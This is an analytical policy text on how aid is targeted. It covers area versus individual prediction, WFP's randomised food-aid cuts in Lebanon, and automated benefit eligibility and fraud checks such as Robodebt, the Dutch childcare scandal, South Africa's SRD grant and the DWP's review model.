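Two versions of the abstract by Shirali and colleagues disagree about when prediction wins. The one in the paper says that prediction wins only when inequality between areas is low "and" the budget is high. The one on the conference website has "or" instead of "and", which would make prediction worthwhile in far more cases. The theorems support "and". Area targeting wins when inequality is high, unless the budget is very large. It also wins when the budget is small compared with the price of prediction. The theorems leave open some cases with low inequality and a high budget, so prediction is not guaranteed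 to win even when both conditions hold.

### Evictions in St. Louis

*Who Pays the RENT?* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about door-to-door outreach that tells tenants about help with eviction. It compares sending workers to every rental property in the neighbourhoods with the highest number of recent evictions with sending them only to properties that a model scores as high-risk. Visiting another property in the same neighbourhood costs 1 unit, and travelling to a different neighbourhood costs more.

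The data cover about 27,000 properties in the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county. The model rated 8.5 percent of them as high risk, but most of those had no eviction case in the following three months. In the county, about 25 percent of high-risk properties had one, compared with 0.5 percent of the others.

The researchers assumed that a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30 percent and that travel between neighbourhoods costs 3 units. With a budget large enough to visit every property in three county neighbourhoods, the targeted policy would prevent 67 evictions and the neighbourhood policy 12. The 30 percent is invented, but any percentage that applied equally to all properties would give the same ratio between the policies. Targeting clearly did better in every case except one, in the county, which combined a low budget, very expensive travel and a requirement to visit the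 riskiest properties first.

*Who Pays the RENT?* gives two reasons for the difference from Shirali and colleagues. First, the St. Louis study includes the cost of travel but not of predictions, while the earlier model does the reverse. Second, although St. Louis is among the most segregated cities in the United States, its eviction risk is spread widely across neighbourhoods by the standards of a mathematical model. The two papers' inequality figures need to be compared with care, because the Gini index in the St. Louis study rises as risk spreads out, whereas in Shirali and colleagues' model it rises as well-off people become more concentrated in certain areas.

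Two other differences seem at least as important. The St. Louis study assumes that a visit cuts every household's risk by the same percentage, so high-risk households gain more. As the Wisconsin figures showed, this assumption alone can make individual scores worthwhile. Evictions are also rare, so outreach workers who knock on every door, even in the worst neighbourhoods, will mostly meet people who were never going to face eviction.

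Shirali and colleagues' formula gives the same answer when need is rare. Suppose 8.5 percent of properties are at risk, the share falls evenly from 17 percent in the worst neighbourhood to zero in the best, and the budget covers 5 percent of properties. The neighbourhood policy would then waste about 83 percent of its visits, and accurate predictions would be worth buying at almost any realistic price. A poor school may have many students who need help, but few tenants are about to lose their homes even in a bad neighbourhood, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

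### What privacy changes

Area targeting appeals to people who worry about privacy because it needs less personal data. Even knowing who receives a benefit can be revealing, since a neighbour who sees someone collect an anti-poverty benefit learns that the person is poor. Jacobsen and Kohli asked in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) whether preventing this kind of disclosure would make area targeting the better choice.

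One study of aid targeting used differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's data barely changes a system's output. An aid decision has to depend on the applicant's own data, so the study used a version in which each person learns only their own result, and one person's data barely affects other people's results. For area targeting, the planner adds random noise to each area's average before ranking the areas. For individual targeting, it adds noise to the counts used to set the cut-off.

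Adding noise to protect privacy had little effect on which strategy did better. In a large population, the losses from the noise become negligible for both strategies if the budget reaches a steady share of people. They might still matter in a programme with very small areas, because an area's average is noisier when fewer people live there. The privacy guarantee covers only what the allocation reveals, so it does not stop the agency from collecting and keeping the data.

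The price of information matters much more. Jacobsen and Kohli consider a planner that must pay to measure each person's welfare, perhaps with a survey. If a fifth of the population can get $200 each, half the population is well off and the Gini index between areas is 0.4, their bounds favour individual targeting only when a survey costs less than about $17 per person. If the index is 0.1, the limit rises to about $33. If measuring someone costs as much as helping them, area targeting is always better.

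When the planner instead trains a model to predict welfare, area targeting gains another advantage. A model that can't predict which students in a school will drop out may still predict fairly well how many will, because individual luck averages out. Jacobsen and Kohli also found that individual targeting does relatively better when average welfare is high. This fits the result from St. Louis, where few households were in danger.

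### A better model or a larger budget

To choose between paying for a better model and helping more people, a planner can estimate how much the model would raise the average benefit per person. If the model takes 10 percent of the budget, the agency can help only 90 percent as many people, so that average has to rise by at least 11 percent to make up for it.

By this test, individual scores in Wisconsin were worth nothing if help raises every at-risk student's chance of graduating by the same 5 percentage points, but up to 18 percent of the budget if help prevents a fixed share of dropouts. In St. Louis, outreach guided by individual scores prevented more than five times as many evictions as outreach without them on the same budget, so a city could spend most of its money on the scores and still prevent more evictions. These figures compare having individual scores with having none. An agency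 that already has a reasonable model would gain less from improving it, and should usually spend the money on helping more people unless it knows that the model misses people who would benefit a great deal.

These calculations don't account for how people respond to the rule. One household can hardly change its neighbourhood's average, so area targeting gives applicants less reason to lie. But it gives local officials more to gain from false figures, since they may supply the data for the whole area, and Colombia's mayors showed that some officials will manipulate data. A larger budget reduces everyone's incentive to misreport, because fewer people have to outscore a neighbour to get help.

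Both purchases are risky if the agency doesn't know whether its help works. Wisconsin produced scores for a decade without finding out whether its help worked. An agency could learn a lot by recording what help each person gets and by drawing lots for the last few places among people whose scores are almost equal. The lottery would make targeting only slightly less accurate, since the scores hardly distinguish those people.

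## Cutting food aid by predicted need

Most of the planners described so far select people to receive help, but the World Food Programme (WFP), a United Nations agency, increasingly has to choose whose aid to end. In Lebanon it stopped giving food parcels to more than half of the households that received them, and it tested four ways of choosing those households.

### From people in need to people assisted

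WFP country offices usually start by choosing areas, commonly those that the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a five-phase international scale, puts in phase 3 ("crisis") or worse. They then select households within those areas, which is part of what WFP calls targeting. If the money cannot cover everyone selected, they move on to prioritisation. They can drop whole areas, often keeping only those in phases 4 and 5, or they can help fewer households, provide aid for a shorter time or reduce the ration.

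Which areas receive aid depends heavily on how need is defined. *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* (Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour, 2024) examines cash aid for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. The farming district of Zahle had 15.6 percent of the refugees who were below the poverty line but only 4.9 percent of those who were short of food. Dividing the budget by poverty therefore sent Zahle about three times as much as dividing it by food insecurity. Switching among four such rules changed the aid of about 35 percent of households but made little difference to how much good the programme did.

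Prioritisation has become more important as money has run short. According to WFP (2026), a strategic evaluation published in January, the number of people facing acute food insecurity in countries where the agency works rose from 135 million in 2019 to over 319 million in 2025. The evaluation's full report, WFP (2026), includes an October 2025 projection that contributions for the year would fall $12.4 billion, or 66 percent, short of what the agency's plans required. The gap was between 32 and 39 percent from 2019 to 2022.

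WFP's funding gap fell from 63 percent in 2023 to 45 percent in 2024, partly because WFP told its offices to plan around the money they expected rather than the need they saw. These figures leave out money carried over from the year before, which would have reduced the 2024 gap to 13 percent. But the 2025 shortfall still led some offices to cut rations even for people in phases 4 and 5.

Offices had often responded to earlier shortages by giving smaller rations to more people. Over 90 percent of the food rations WFP handed out without conditions in 2023 did not meet nutritional needs, and neither did 80 percent in 2024. WFP now plans to give fewer people more food each, so a household that the ranking misses will go without a larger ration.

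### The Lebanon experiment

WFP began giving monthly food parcels to Lebanese households in 2020, after the country's economy collapsed. By the end of 2023 it could afford to keep only 25,160 of the 58,501 households whose aid was due for renewal in January. It divided the households at random into four groups, ranked each group by a different method, and kept giving parcels to the 43 percent ranked most vulnerable in each group. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

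Three of the methods were proxy means tests trained on the same national survey. One predicted spending per person. Another predicted a food consumption score, which runs from 0 to 112 and depends on how often a household eats different kinds of food. The third predicted an index that combines spending, food and the ability to cope with shocks. For the fourth method, a categorical score, the researchers asked 28 local experts to name the ten most important signs of need, then gave each household points for the signs it showed, without predicting any outcome.

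They also worked out what all four methods would have decided for every household. The methods disagreed on 61 percent of households. If two methods would have kept a household and two would have cut it, the random draw gave it a 50 percent chance of keeping its parcels. The researchers could therefore compare similar households that differed only in the result of the draw. They surveyed a sample of 6,400 about six months after the cut and again after about a year, in January and February 2025.

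| | Proxy means tests | Categorical score |
|---|---|---|
| Households kept that were headed by a woman | 25–32% | 53% |
| Households kept whose head was unemployed | 28–36% | 61% |
| Households cut that had below-median wealth | 30% | 38% |

The categorical score favoured households with familiar signs of hardship and cut more households with few assets than the proxy tests did. The asset comparison is slightly unfair to the categorical score, because the wealth measure came from the same census as the proxy tests' inputs. The proxy tests also disagreed with one another a good deal, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between their selections.

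### Who appealed

WFP texted households that their aid was ending and that they could appeal, without mentioning the method used to select them. About 52 percent of those cut appealed. The rate was 56 percent under the categorical score and 50 percent under the test that predicted spending. Baliki and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people accepted the categorical score's decisions less.

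Appeals are a rough guide to need, since half of the households that no method would have kept also appealed. But the rate rose to 62 percent among households that all three other methods would have kept. These households could not have known what the other methods would have decided, so their appeals probably carried some information about need. Baliki and colleagues recommend combining methods and giving priority to households that several methods identify, an approach WFP has begun to try in Lebanon.

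### Why the averages look the same

None of the four methods consistently left its whole group better fed or more satisfied with life than the others. This is limited evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, because differences between the methods would have little effect on a whole-group average. The proxy tests' selections overlap so much that replacing one test with another would move parcels from about 11 percent of households to a different 11 percent. If losing the parcels lowered life satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations in one of those groups and not at all in the other, the average for the whole population would change by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

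Even if the two methods chose households independently of each other, switching between them would change whether about 25 percent of households got a parcel, and the average would change by 0.05. The registered plan, *Re-targeting Humanitarian Assistance* (Baliki, Dunsch and Guariso, 2024), estimated that the sample could detect differences of 0.1 or more. The experiment could therefore easily show that the methods chose different people, but it had little chance of showing which choice did more good.

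Some indirect evidence favours the proxy tests. Six months after the cut, the households that the tests had kept on food aid were still skipping meals or borrowing food more often than those they had removed. There was no such difference under the categorical score. Baliki and colleagues think the score selected less needy households, but they acknowledge that it may instead have selected households that benefited more from the parcels. As in the Kenyan cash study, need and benefit are hard to tell apart once the aid has arrived.

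### What losing the parcels did

The comparison between similar households gives a much clearer answer about the cut itself.

| Effect of losing the parcels | After about six months | After about a year |
|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score | 3% lower | No significant difference |
| Days a week eating pulses | 0.33 fewer | 0.20 fewer |
| Monthly spending on food | $13.42 higher | $11.00 higher |
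| Index of harmful coping (0 to 56) | 0.70 higher | 1.26 higher |
| Life satisfaction | 0.11 standard deviations lower | 0.18 lower |
| Trust in UN agencies and charities | 0.25 standard deviations lower | 0.13 lower |

The coping index measures how often a household does things such as eating smaller meals or borrowing food. Its early rise could be due to chance, but the later rise is well established. After six months, households that had lost their parcels were also 4 percentage points more likely to have sold household goods. After a year, they were 2 percentage points more likely to have sold something they needed to earn a living.

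The later figures probably understate the harm. War with Israel escalated in the autumn of 2024, and by the second survey WFP had given three months of emergency cash to 74 percent of the households whose aid it had cut. These households still trusted aid agencies less than households that had never lost their parcels.

Households bought more food, mostly on credit, to replace the lost parcels. But they spent only $13 more a month, about 40 percent of the price of one parcel, and a family of four had been getting two. An analyst who looked only at food purchases would think the families who had lost aid were doing better. WFP's proxy test is based on a spending measure that also counts food received as aid. This avoids the mistake, but it makes households look less poor because they are getting help.

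Poorer households were less able to make up the loss. Households that only one method would have kept raised their food spending by 0.2 standard deviations, while those that three methods would have kept showed no significant rise in the first survey. The choice of whom to cut therefore matters to the affected households, even if it hardly changes the average.

WFP also gave six more months of parcels to 960 of the households it was cutting, and told them when the aid would end. Baliki and colleagues found no sign that these households prepared. When their parcels stopped, they ended up in much the same position as households that had received almost no notice. They probably had too little to save, so they could not act on the warning.

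### Errors and appeals that go nowhere

The strategic evaluation found that WFP does not systematically collect data on inclusion and exclusion errors, although earlier audits had pointed out the same problem. Of the seven countries the evaluators studied, only Jordan compared the food security of aid recipients with that of non-recipients. Elsewhere, WFP might ask recipients whether they knew the selection criteria, but their answers give little information about who was left out.

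Appeals could fill part of this gap, but country offices often cannot act on them. Once they have fixed the number of people to help, they set budgets, order food and sign contracts with partners, keeping little or nothing in reserve for valid appeals. In Lebanon, roughly 17,000 households appealed. By June 2024, WFP had reversed its decision in fewer than 1 percent of those cases, and it later accepted about another 2 percent. An office with 25,160 places that initially filled 98 percent of them would have had about 500 left for the strongest appeals.

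Recipients also change the allocation after delivery by sharing food with relatives and neighbours. In *The hidden costs of opaque targeting*, de Soye and Saghir (2026) point out that people may prefer to get less if more of them benefit. Sharing partly undoes an attempt to concentrate aid on a few households, and it makes the effect of the aid harder to measure. If families in Lebanon who kept their parcels shared them with neighbours who had lost theirs, the experiment would have underestimated the parcels' value.

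### Theories about a hidden formula

Secrecy seems to protect WFP's scores from manipulation. In the refugee programme, only a few UN staff and researchers could see the scores, and Altındağ and colleagues report no evidence of manipulation around the thresholds over several years. In Colombia, where officials had the formula, there was evidence of manipulation.

But people who do not know the rule try to guess it. *Transparency and Accountability from the Bottom-Up* (Rodgers and Saghir, 2025) draws on three Lebanese studies of cash aid. In 8 of 12 focus groups, participants said that selection was largely a matter of luck. A Palestinian man compared registering to entering a lottery. Others tried to work out the formula from their interview questions. One man, asked whether his house was tiled, rented and furnished, wondered whether owning furniture meant that "they don't feed you". De Soye,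 who led the focus group research, and Saghir conclude that the opacity of the proxy means test was the main source of misinformation about aid.

The people who blamed luck were partly right. De Soye and Saghir cite an evaluation that classed about 90 percent of refugee households in Lebanon as severely vulnerable, so a formula has little to rank them by. In WFP's experiment with Lebanese households, a random draw decided the outcome for the 61 percent on whom the methods disagreed.

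These theories affect what people do. Three Syrians in one of the studies had not applied for Lebanon's disability allowance because someone had wrongly told them that their nationality ruled them out. Other people stopped applying because a past rejection had discouraged them. The planner's records then lack people who may be in need, as with poor formal workers in Brazil. In *Racing against rumours*, Kilani also found that unverified information in Lebanon influences whether people register for aid and even whether they return home. People get much of it from WhatsApp groups, religious leaders and former charity workers because they find official channels slow or hard to reach.

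Beliefs about who gets aid can turn people against one another. Many Lebanese believe that aid favours Syrians, and Rodgers and Saghir link such beliefs to local curfews, forced evictions and the destruction of property. In WFP's experiment, households that lost their parcels trusted migrants only slightly less after six months, by 0.08 standard deviations, perhaps because aid to Syrian refugees had continued. The difference was gone by the second survey.

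People seem to react more to what they can see than to the rule itself. Separate queues at cash machines convince some Lebanese that Syrians get better treatment. The disability allowance covers all nationalities, and its recipients did not complain of favouritism, although Syrians qualify under a broader definition of disability than Lebanese applicants do. Rodgers and Saghir suggest that they did not complain because everyone collects the money at the same shops. The interviews cannot show how common any of these beliefs are, and both papers argue for universal benefits. But the strategic evaluation reached a similar conclusion from other countries. People generally accepted the aim of helping the most vulnerable, but relations within the community suffered where WFP withheld information about how it chose recipients.

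### Letting the community choose

WFP most often chooses households by asking the community. Residents or their representatives help set the criteria or pick the recipients, often with a local charity running the process. WFP's evaluators report that people usually accept the results more readily than those of a data-driven method. The method also works where WFP has little data or cannot safely run a large survey.

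Neighbours may know things that an annual census misses. They could notice within days, for example, that a family's only earner had left. Airbel Impact Lab's *Community Consultation on Multi-Purpose Cash Assistance Targeting* found that Syrian refugees in Lebanon saw vulnerability as something that changes, and judged it by factors including debt, working skills and the state of a family's shelter.

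Influential people can steer aid to their relatives or supporters, a weakness known as elite capture. The strategic evaluation found that some community consultations had no safeguards against it, and that in some cases women and excluded groups had little real say. Officials in Colombia had to invent answers to get a household past the formula, but a village leader who controls the meeting can simply name the household, which may leave no irregularities in the records. Wide acceptance doesn't prove that the selection is fair, because the people left out may be those least able to object.

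Earlier experiments that Baliki and colleagues review found that proxy means tests identified vulnerable households slightly better than community selection did, but found no significant difference in the programmes' overall impact. WFP has no systematic evidence on how its methods compare in accuracy or cost. Some of its offices now combine them. In Haiti, for example, staff start with the government's social registry and ask communities to check the names. Residents can then catch the formula's mistakes, and WFP can compare the community's choices with the registry list.

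### Asking food banks what they need

A planner can also let recipients show what they need instead of predicting it, at least when the recipients are organisations. Feeding America, a national network of food banks in the United States, used to offer donated loads to food banks in turn, using a formula based on local poverty and the weight of food each had received. A food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes could be offered more potatoes. Since 2005, food banks have bid for loads with an artificial currency, and those serving more poor people get more of it. A food bank that is short of cereal can bid high for cereal and not bid for potatoes.

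Bidding discourages exaggeration because currency spent on one load can't be spent on another, whereas someone who inflates a survey answer usually gives up nothing. The bids show which food each food bank values most, but not which area is hungriest, because a food bank with more currency can bid more for everything. Feeding America still uses a formula to decide how much currency each food bank gets.

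Since 2024, a system in Indiana has matched food to food banks without bidding. It serves Food Drop, a programme that finds recipients for truckloads of food that buyers have rejected. An employee used to choose the destination, and a few food banks got most of the loads. The software is designed to spread the food fairly without sending drivers too far out of their way. It needs no estimate of any family's poverty, but it also cannot measure whether the food reaches the families who need it most.

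WFP could not have used either system to decide which households in Lebanon to cut. Before families could bid for parcels, someone would have to decide how much currency to give each of them, and doing that fairly would require knowing how poor they were. Dividing currency among food banks is easier because a formula can use the poverty rate of the area each food bank serves, which the food bank can do little to change.

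## Automated eligibility and fraud checks in cash benefits

WFP had to cut people off because it had a fixed number of parcels. Many government cash benefits have no such limit, and everyone who meets the legal conditions has a right to the money. A government that wants to spend less without changing those conditions has to find claimants who do not meet them. Computers let a department cheaply compare millions of claims with tax or bank records, but one mistake in the comparison can affect hundreds of thousands of people.

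### From a data match to an appeal

A check usually begins when software compares a claim with other records, such as employers' wage reports. These records may be out of date or measure the wrong thing. L'Orient Today's *In Middle East, poor miss out as 'faulty' algorithms target aid* reports that researchers found aid programmes in Lebanon and Yemen using census data more than ten years old. Claimants who learn which records are checked may keep their income out of them by avoiding bank deposits or by avoiding formal jobs, as the coworkers in Uruguay did.

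A rule or a score then determines what happens to the claim. A rule might treat every mismatch as an overpayment, while a score might pick out the claims that staff should look at first. A legal error in a rule applies to everyone at once. A score can be wrong more often about one group than another, and claimants can seldom tell because each knows only their own case.

The department next sends a notice asking for evidence. Some people never receive it, while others cannot find documents from years ago or object to providing what it asks for. Scottish Courts' *Q for Judicial Review* (2026) lists an August hearing for a person on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, who challenged a demand for unredacted transaction data in a review that led to a suspension. People who give up at this stage can appear to be hiding something.

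If the department stops payments while it investigates, an honest claimant bears much of the burden of the check. Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K told Big Issue that Universal Credit suspensions can go on for months. If the department demands repayment of past benefits, some people will pay money they do not owe. Suppose it claims $600 from someone who has a 70 percent chance of overturning the debt. Disputing it would save them $420 on average, but if they think their chance is only 10 percent, they may prefer to pay in instalments.

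Appeals correct only the mistakes that people contest. If a department makes 1,000 wrong decisions, 200 people appeal and 150 win, its staff learn of 150 mistakes. The other 850 stay on file as correct decisions and become training data for any model built from those records.

### Australia's averaged incomes

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. If that figure did not match what the person had reported, they had to disprove the debt.

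Suppose someone earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Their income averaged over the year is $800 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the scheme calculates an overpayment of $350 a fortnight, or $4,550 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised in this way against Deanna Amato was invalid. In 2021 the same court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, in some cases by taking their tax refunds. The government refunded the money and settled a class action for a further A$112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

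The method was wrong from the start for people who had reported their earnings honestly, so feedback explains very little of this. Their reactions mattered later, because whenever someone paid a false debt without disputing it, the debt was recorded as a successful recovery. The appeal system also failed to stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, so other people with the same kind of debt could not cite them.

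### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal began with real fraud. In 2013 journalists reported that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to register briefly at Dutch addresses and collect benefits. Politicians demanded tougher checks, and the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, applied them to families who had nothing to do with the gangs. In one case it stopped payments to more than 200 families because they used the same childcare agency.

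The heaviest losses came from how officials and judges interpreted the law. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a family could not prove it had paid the last €500 of its share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, which might be €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this approach until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed smaller repayments. Before that ruling, parents who appealed were likely to lose even if their mistake was tiny. Officials also denied ordinary repayment plans to parents they labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

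A model made some families more likely to be checked. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning system to choose which applications staff would examine. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection regulator found unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

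The algorithm was only partly to blame. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent families into a process that turned a missing €500 into a debt of €10,000, though the model did affect which families were sent. Officials were also responding to political pressure not to miss fraud, and they faced little comparable pressure over false accusations until the scandal broke.

### Jordan's Takaful programme

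Jordan uses a proxy means test to rank applicants for Takaful, a cash programme supported by the World Bank. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that the formula missed many people because their hardships did not fit its model of poverty. Amos Toh, one of its researchers, told L'Orient Today that such algorithms capture a household's situation at only one moment.

One exclusion came from citizenship law. The programme bases aid on a household's number of Jordanians, and a Jordanian woman cannot pass her nationality to her children. If the programme paid 20 dinars per citizen, a family of seven with two Jordanian parents would get 140 dinars, while the same family with an Egyptian father would get 20. L'Orient Today interviewed a mother of five in this position, who thought the programme had rejected her because it treated her as a single person. She was going into debt to buy milk and nappies.

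Applicants reacted to the system mostly by trying to avoid mistakes. Many went to a registration centre for help because they feared that an error on the form would lead to rejection, and some people who were not used to computers did not apply online. None of this suggests that gaming the system caused the exclusions. More accurate predictions would not help the mother of five if the rule leaves her children out of the calculation.

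The World Bank replied that no targeting method is perfect and that countries had invested in complaint procedures. It credited Takaful with reducing poverty by 1.4 percent between 2019 and 2021. Sikandra Kurdi, a researcher who has assessed such programmes for the bank, called the formula a fair way to choose recipients when a country cannot afford to pay everyone. That may be right, but a country would still need to know how many eligible families the formula excludes, which a fall in the poverty rate does not show.

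### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa launched its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month, about $23. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the computer's decision final. The system checked applicants against government databases and looked for money in their bank accounts. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for somebody else.

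Suppose a woman with no income borrows R400 from her sister, and a neighbour sends R300 through her account to buy groceries. The check would reject her because the R700 entering her account exceeds the monthly income limit, which was R624 when the High Court ruled on the system.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, according to Wits University, which attributes the fall to the new application process. The process cannot explain all of the fall, because the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 before the government raised it again that August. Some people therefore lost the grant because the rule became stricter, rather than because it was applied wrongly.

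In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant progressively and raise the income limit with the cost of living. Judge Leonard Twala found that the design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*).

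The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups that brought the case put the rate of wrongful exclusion from database errors at 33 percent and said that 99 percent of appeals failed. If these figures from one side of the case held for 1,000 rejected applicants who all appealed, 330 would have been entitled to the grant and at most 10 would have received it on appeal. Applicants could appeal only online, which also shut out many of the people whom the first decision was most likely to miss.

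The Treasury's main argument to the judges was that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. Paying R370 a month to the present 8 million recipients costs about R36 billion a year, and paying it to all 18.3 million people in the government's original target group would cost about R81 billion. The Treasury's figure must therefore also include larger payments or a higher income limit, and fixing the vetting alone would cost much less.

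On 25 November, Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government was still waiting for the court's judgment before finalising a permanent income support policy.

The bank check gives people a reason to take money in cash or use a relative's account, which would make the bank data a worse guide to income. There seem to be no reliable figures on how many people do this, and the system would have misread loans as income even if nobody had done so. Some people failed to apply because they lacked online access, not because they were responding to an incentive. One of the appeal judges asked why people who could not afford a phone should have to apply online.

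### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid the mistakes of the childcare scandal. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications so staff could decide which to investigate. The city left out nationality, gender and age, limited the model to 15 characteristics, chose a type of model that staff could inspect, and consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

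The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, even though it did not use nationality. Developers corrected this by changing how much weight each past case had in the training data. The city then tried the model for three months in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications. Dutch people and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the ones that deserved investigation. The city stopped the project later that year.

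Applicants had only three months to learn how a secret score worked, so their reactions probably did not cause the measured bias. More likely, the correction suited the old cases but not the new applicants, and some of the bias could have been chance because there were so few new cases. The old cases were also a poor basis for a model because they came from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. The pilot did succeed as a test, because the city compared the model with its caseworkers before relying on it and ended the project when the results were bad.

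### How selective checks bias the next model

A department knows whether a claim was correct only if somebody checked it. Suppose a city has two districts, north and south, each with 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. Staff can check 500 claims a year. They have heard rumours about the north, so they check 400 randomly chosen claims there and 100 in the south.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
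| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Checks in the first year | 400 | 100 |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Error rate if unchecked claims count as correct | 4% | 1% |
| Checks in the second year | 500 | 0 |
| Errors found | 50 | 0 |

If analysts count every unchecked claim as correct, the north looks four times as risky as the south. A model trained on these data sends all of the next year's checks to the north. Staff find 50 errors there and none in the south, which seems to confirm the model, although the districts are identical.

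Analysts can avoid this mistake by training only on checked claims. In the first year, this gives the correct error rate of 10 percent in both districts, but only because staff chose claims at random within each district. If they had instead checked the 100 southern claims that neighbours had reported, and 30 were wrong, the model would have learned an error rate of 30 percent for the south. By the second year, there are no new southern data to learn from.

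Claimants' reactions to checks can distort even perfect data. Suppose 200 northerners with correct claims give up their benefit because they cannot face another review, while everyone with an incorrect claim stays. The north then has 100 wrong claims out of 800, so its error rate has risen from 10 to 12.5 percent although nobody has made a new error. A model would recommend more checks there. If instead the checks lead half of the northerners with incorrect claims to correct them, and nobody gives up, the rate falls to 5 percent and the old data overstate the risk.

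The usual remedy is to choose some checks at random from all claims. Random checks find fewer errors than well-targeted ones, however, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If the city made 100 of its 500 checks at random, it would check about 50 claims in each district and could estimate each error rate only to within about 8 percentage points. Getting to within 2 points would take more than 860 checks per district. A city this small would have to combine several years of random checks, but a national department could reach that number easily.

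### Britain's test on Universal Credit reviews

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now testing a model that could run into this problem on a much larger scale. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the model identifies claims for review and that staff make all the decisions. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that the department had told an MP four weeks earlier that it did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true because the reviews look for any incorrect payment, including an underpayment or an honest mistake, but a claimant's payments may still stop during a review.

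Targeted Case Review, the programme behind the test, had about 6,000 staff by March 2025. They had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. That is about £505 per review, and at that rate the £13.6 billion the department expects to save by March 2030 would take about 27 million reviews. The reviews had also found a smaller share of incorrect claims than the department expected, so it has a strong reason to want a better way of choosing whom to review.

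The department has some experience with a similar model, which looks for fraud in Universal Credit advances, the early payments available to people waiting for their first full payment. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the department says this model is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. The model's usefulness depends on how common fraud is. If 2 in 100 randomly chosen advances were fraudulent, about 6 in 100 flagged advances would be, and the other 94 would be legitimate.

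The department's own assessment found that the model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* adds that age was the only protected characteristic for which the department could fully measure the potential for discrimination. Selective checks in the past could produce this pattern, but the published figures are not enough to rule out other causes.

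The department told MPs earlier that its AI for case reviews would identify fraud using details from historical cases, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*. If officials selected those cases because they looked suspicious, the new model will reflect the officials' choices. A better source is the random sample of claims that the department's staff review each year to measure errors, described in *Background information and methodology note unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system*. Those reviews could show how often the new model misses incorrect claims and which groups it wrongly flags. Advances have no such random programme, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), and the department's estimate of fraud in them for 2024/25 ranges from zero to £60 million.

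In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect case reviews to reach millions of people in the coming years. The test should therefore also count people who drop their claims during a review. If the department records every dropped claim as an error it caught, the model will look more accurate each time an honest claimant gives up.

### Messages instead of investigations

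A wrong fraud prediction does much less damage if it has almost no consequences for the claimant. In 2016 researchers ran an experiment with New Mexico's unemployment office, which requires claimants to report each week whether they have worked. An algorithm gave each weekly claim a risk score from 1 to 100. A random group of claimants saw a pop-up message if they reported no earnings, and could then change their answer, while a control group saw no message. Some messages said that nearly everyone in the claimant's county reported honestly, and others mentioned audits, penalties or the harm to other unemployed people.

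The experiment covered 9,833 people and 22,457 weekly claims over three weeks. The messages had no statistically significant effect across all claims. But among claims with a score of 80 or more, 7.1 percent of people in the message group reported work, compared with 3.5 percent in the control group. The office did not target the messages by score, but targeting high-risk claims would have captured nearly all of the benefit, which came from the top fifth of the risk scale.

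The effect is large in relative terms, but it amounts to about 36 extra disclosures per 1,000 high-risk claims. More than 900 of the 1,000 still reported no work, and many of those claimants were presumably telling the truth. A false match in New Mexico took up a few seconds of someone's time and perhaps annoyed them, whereas one in Australia could cost someone thousands of dollars.

The messages led the high-risk group to disclose about $23,000 in extra earnings in three weeks, which the researchers extrapolate to as much as $400,000 a year. That assumes people would keep responding to messages they had seen many times. The researchers had too few audits to check whether the extra reports were accurate, though claimants had little reason to invent earnings that would reduce their benefit.

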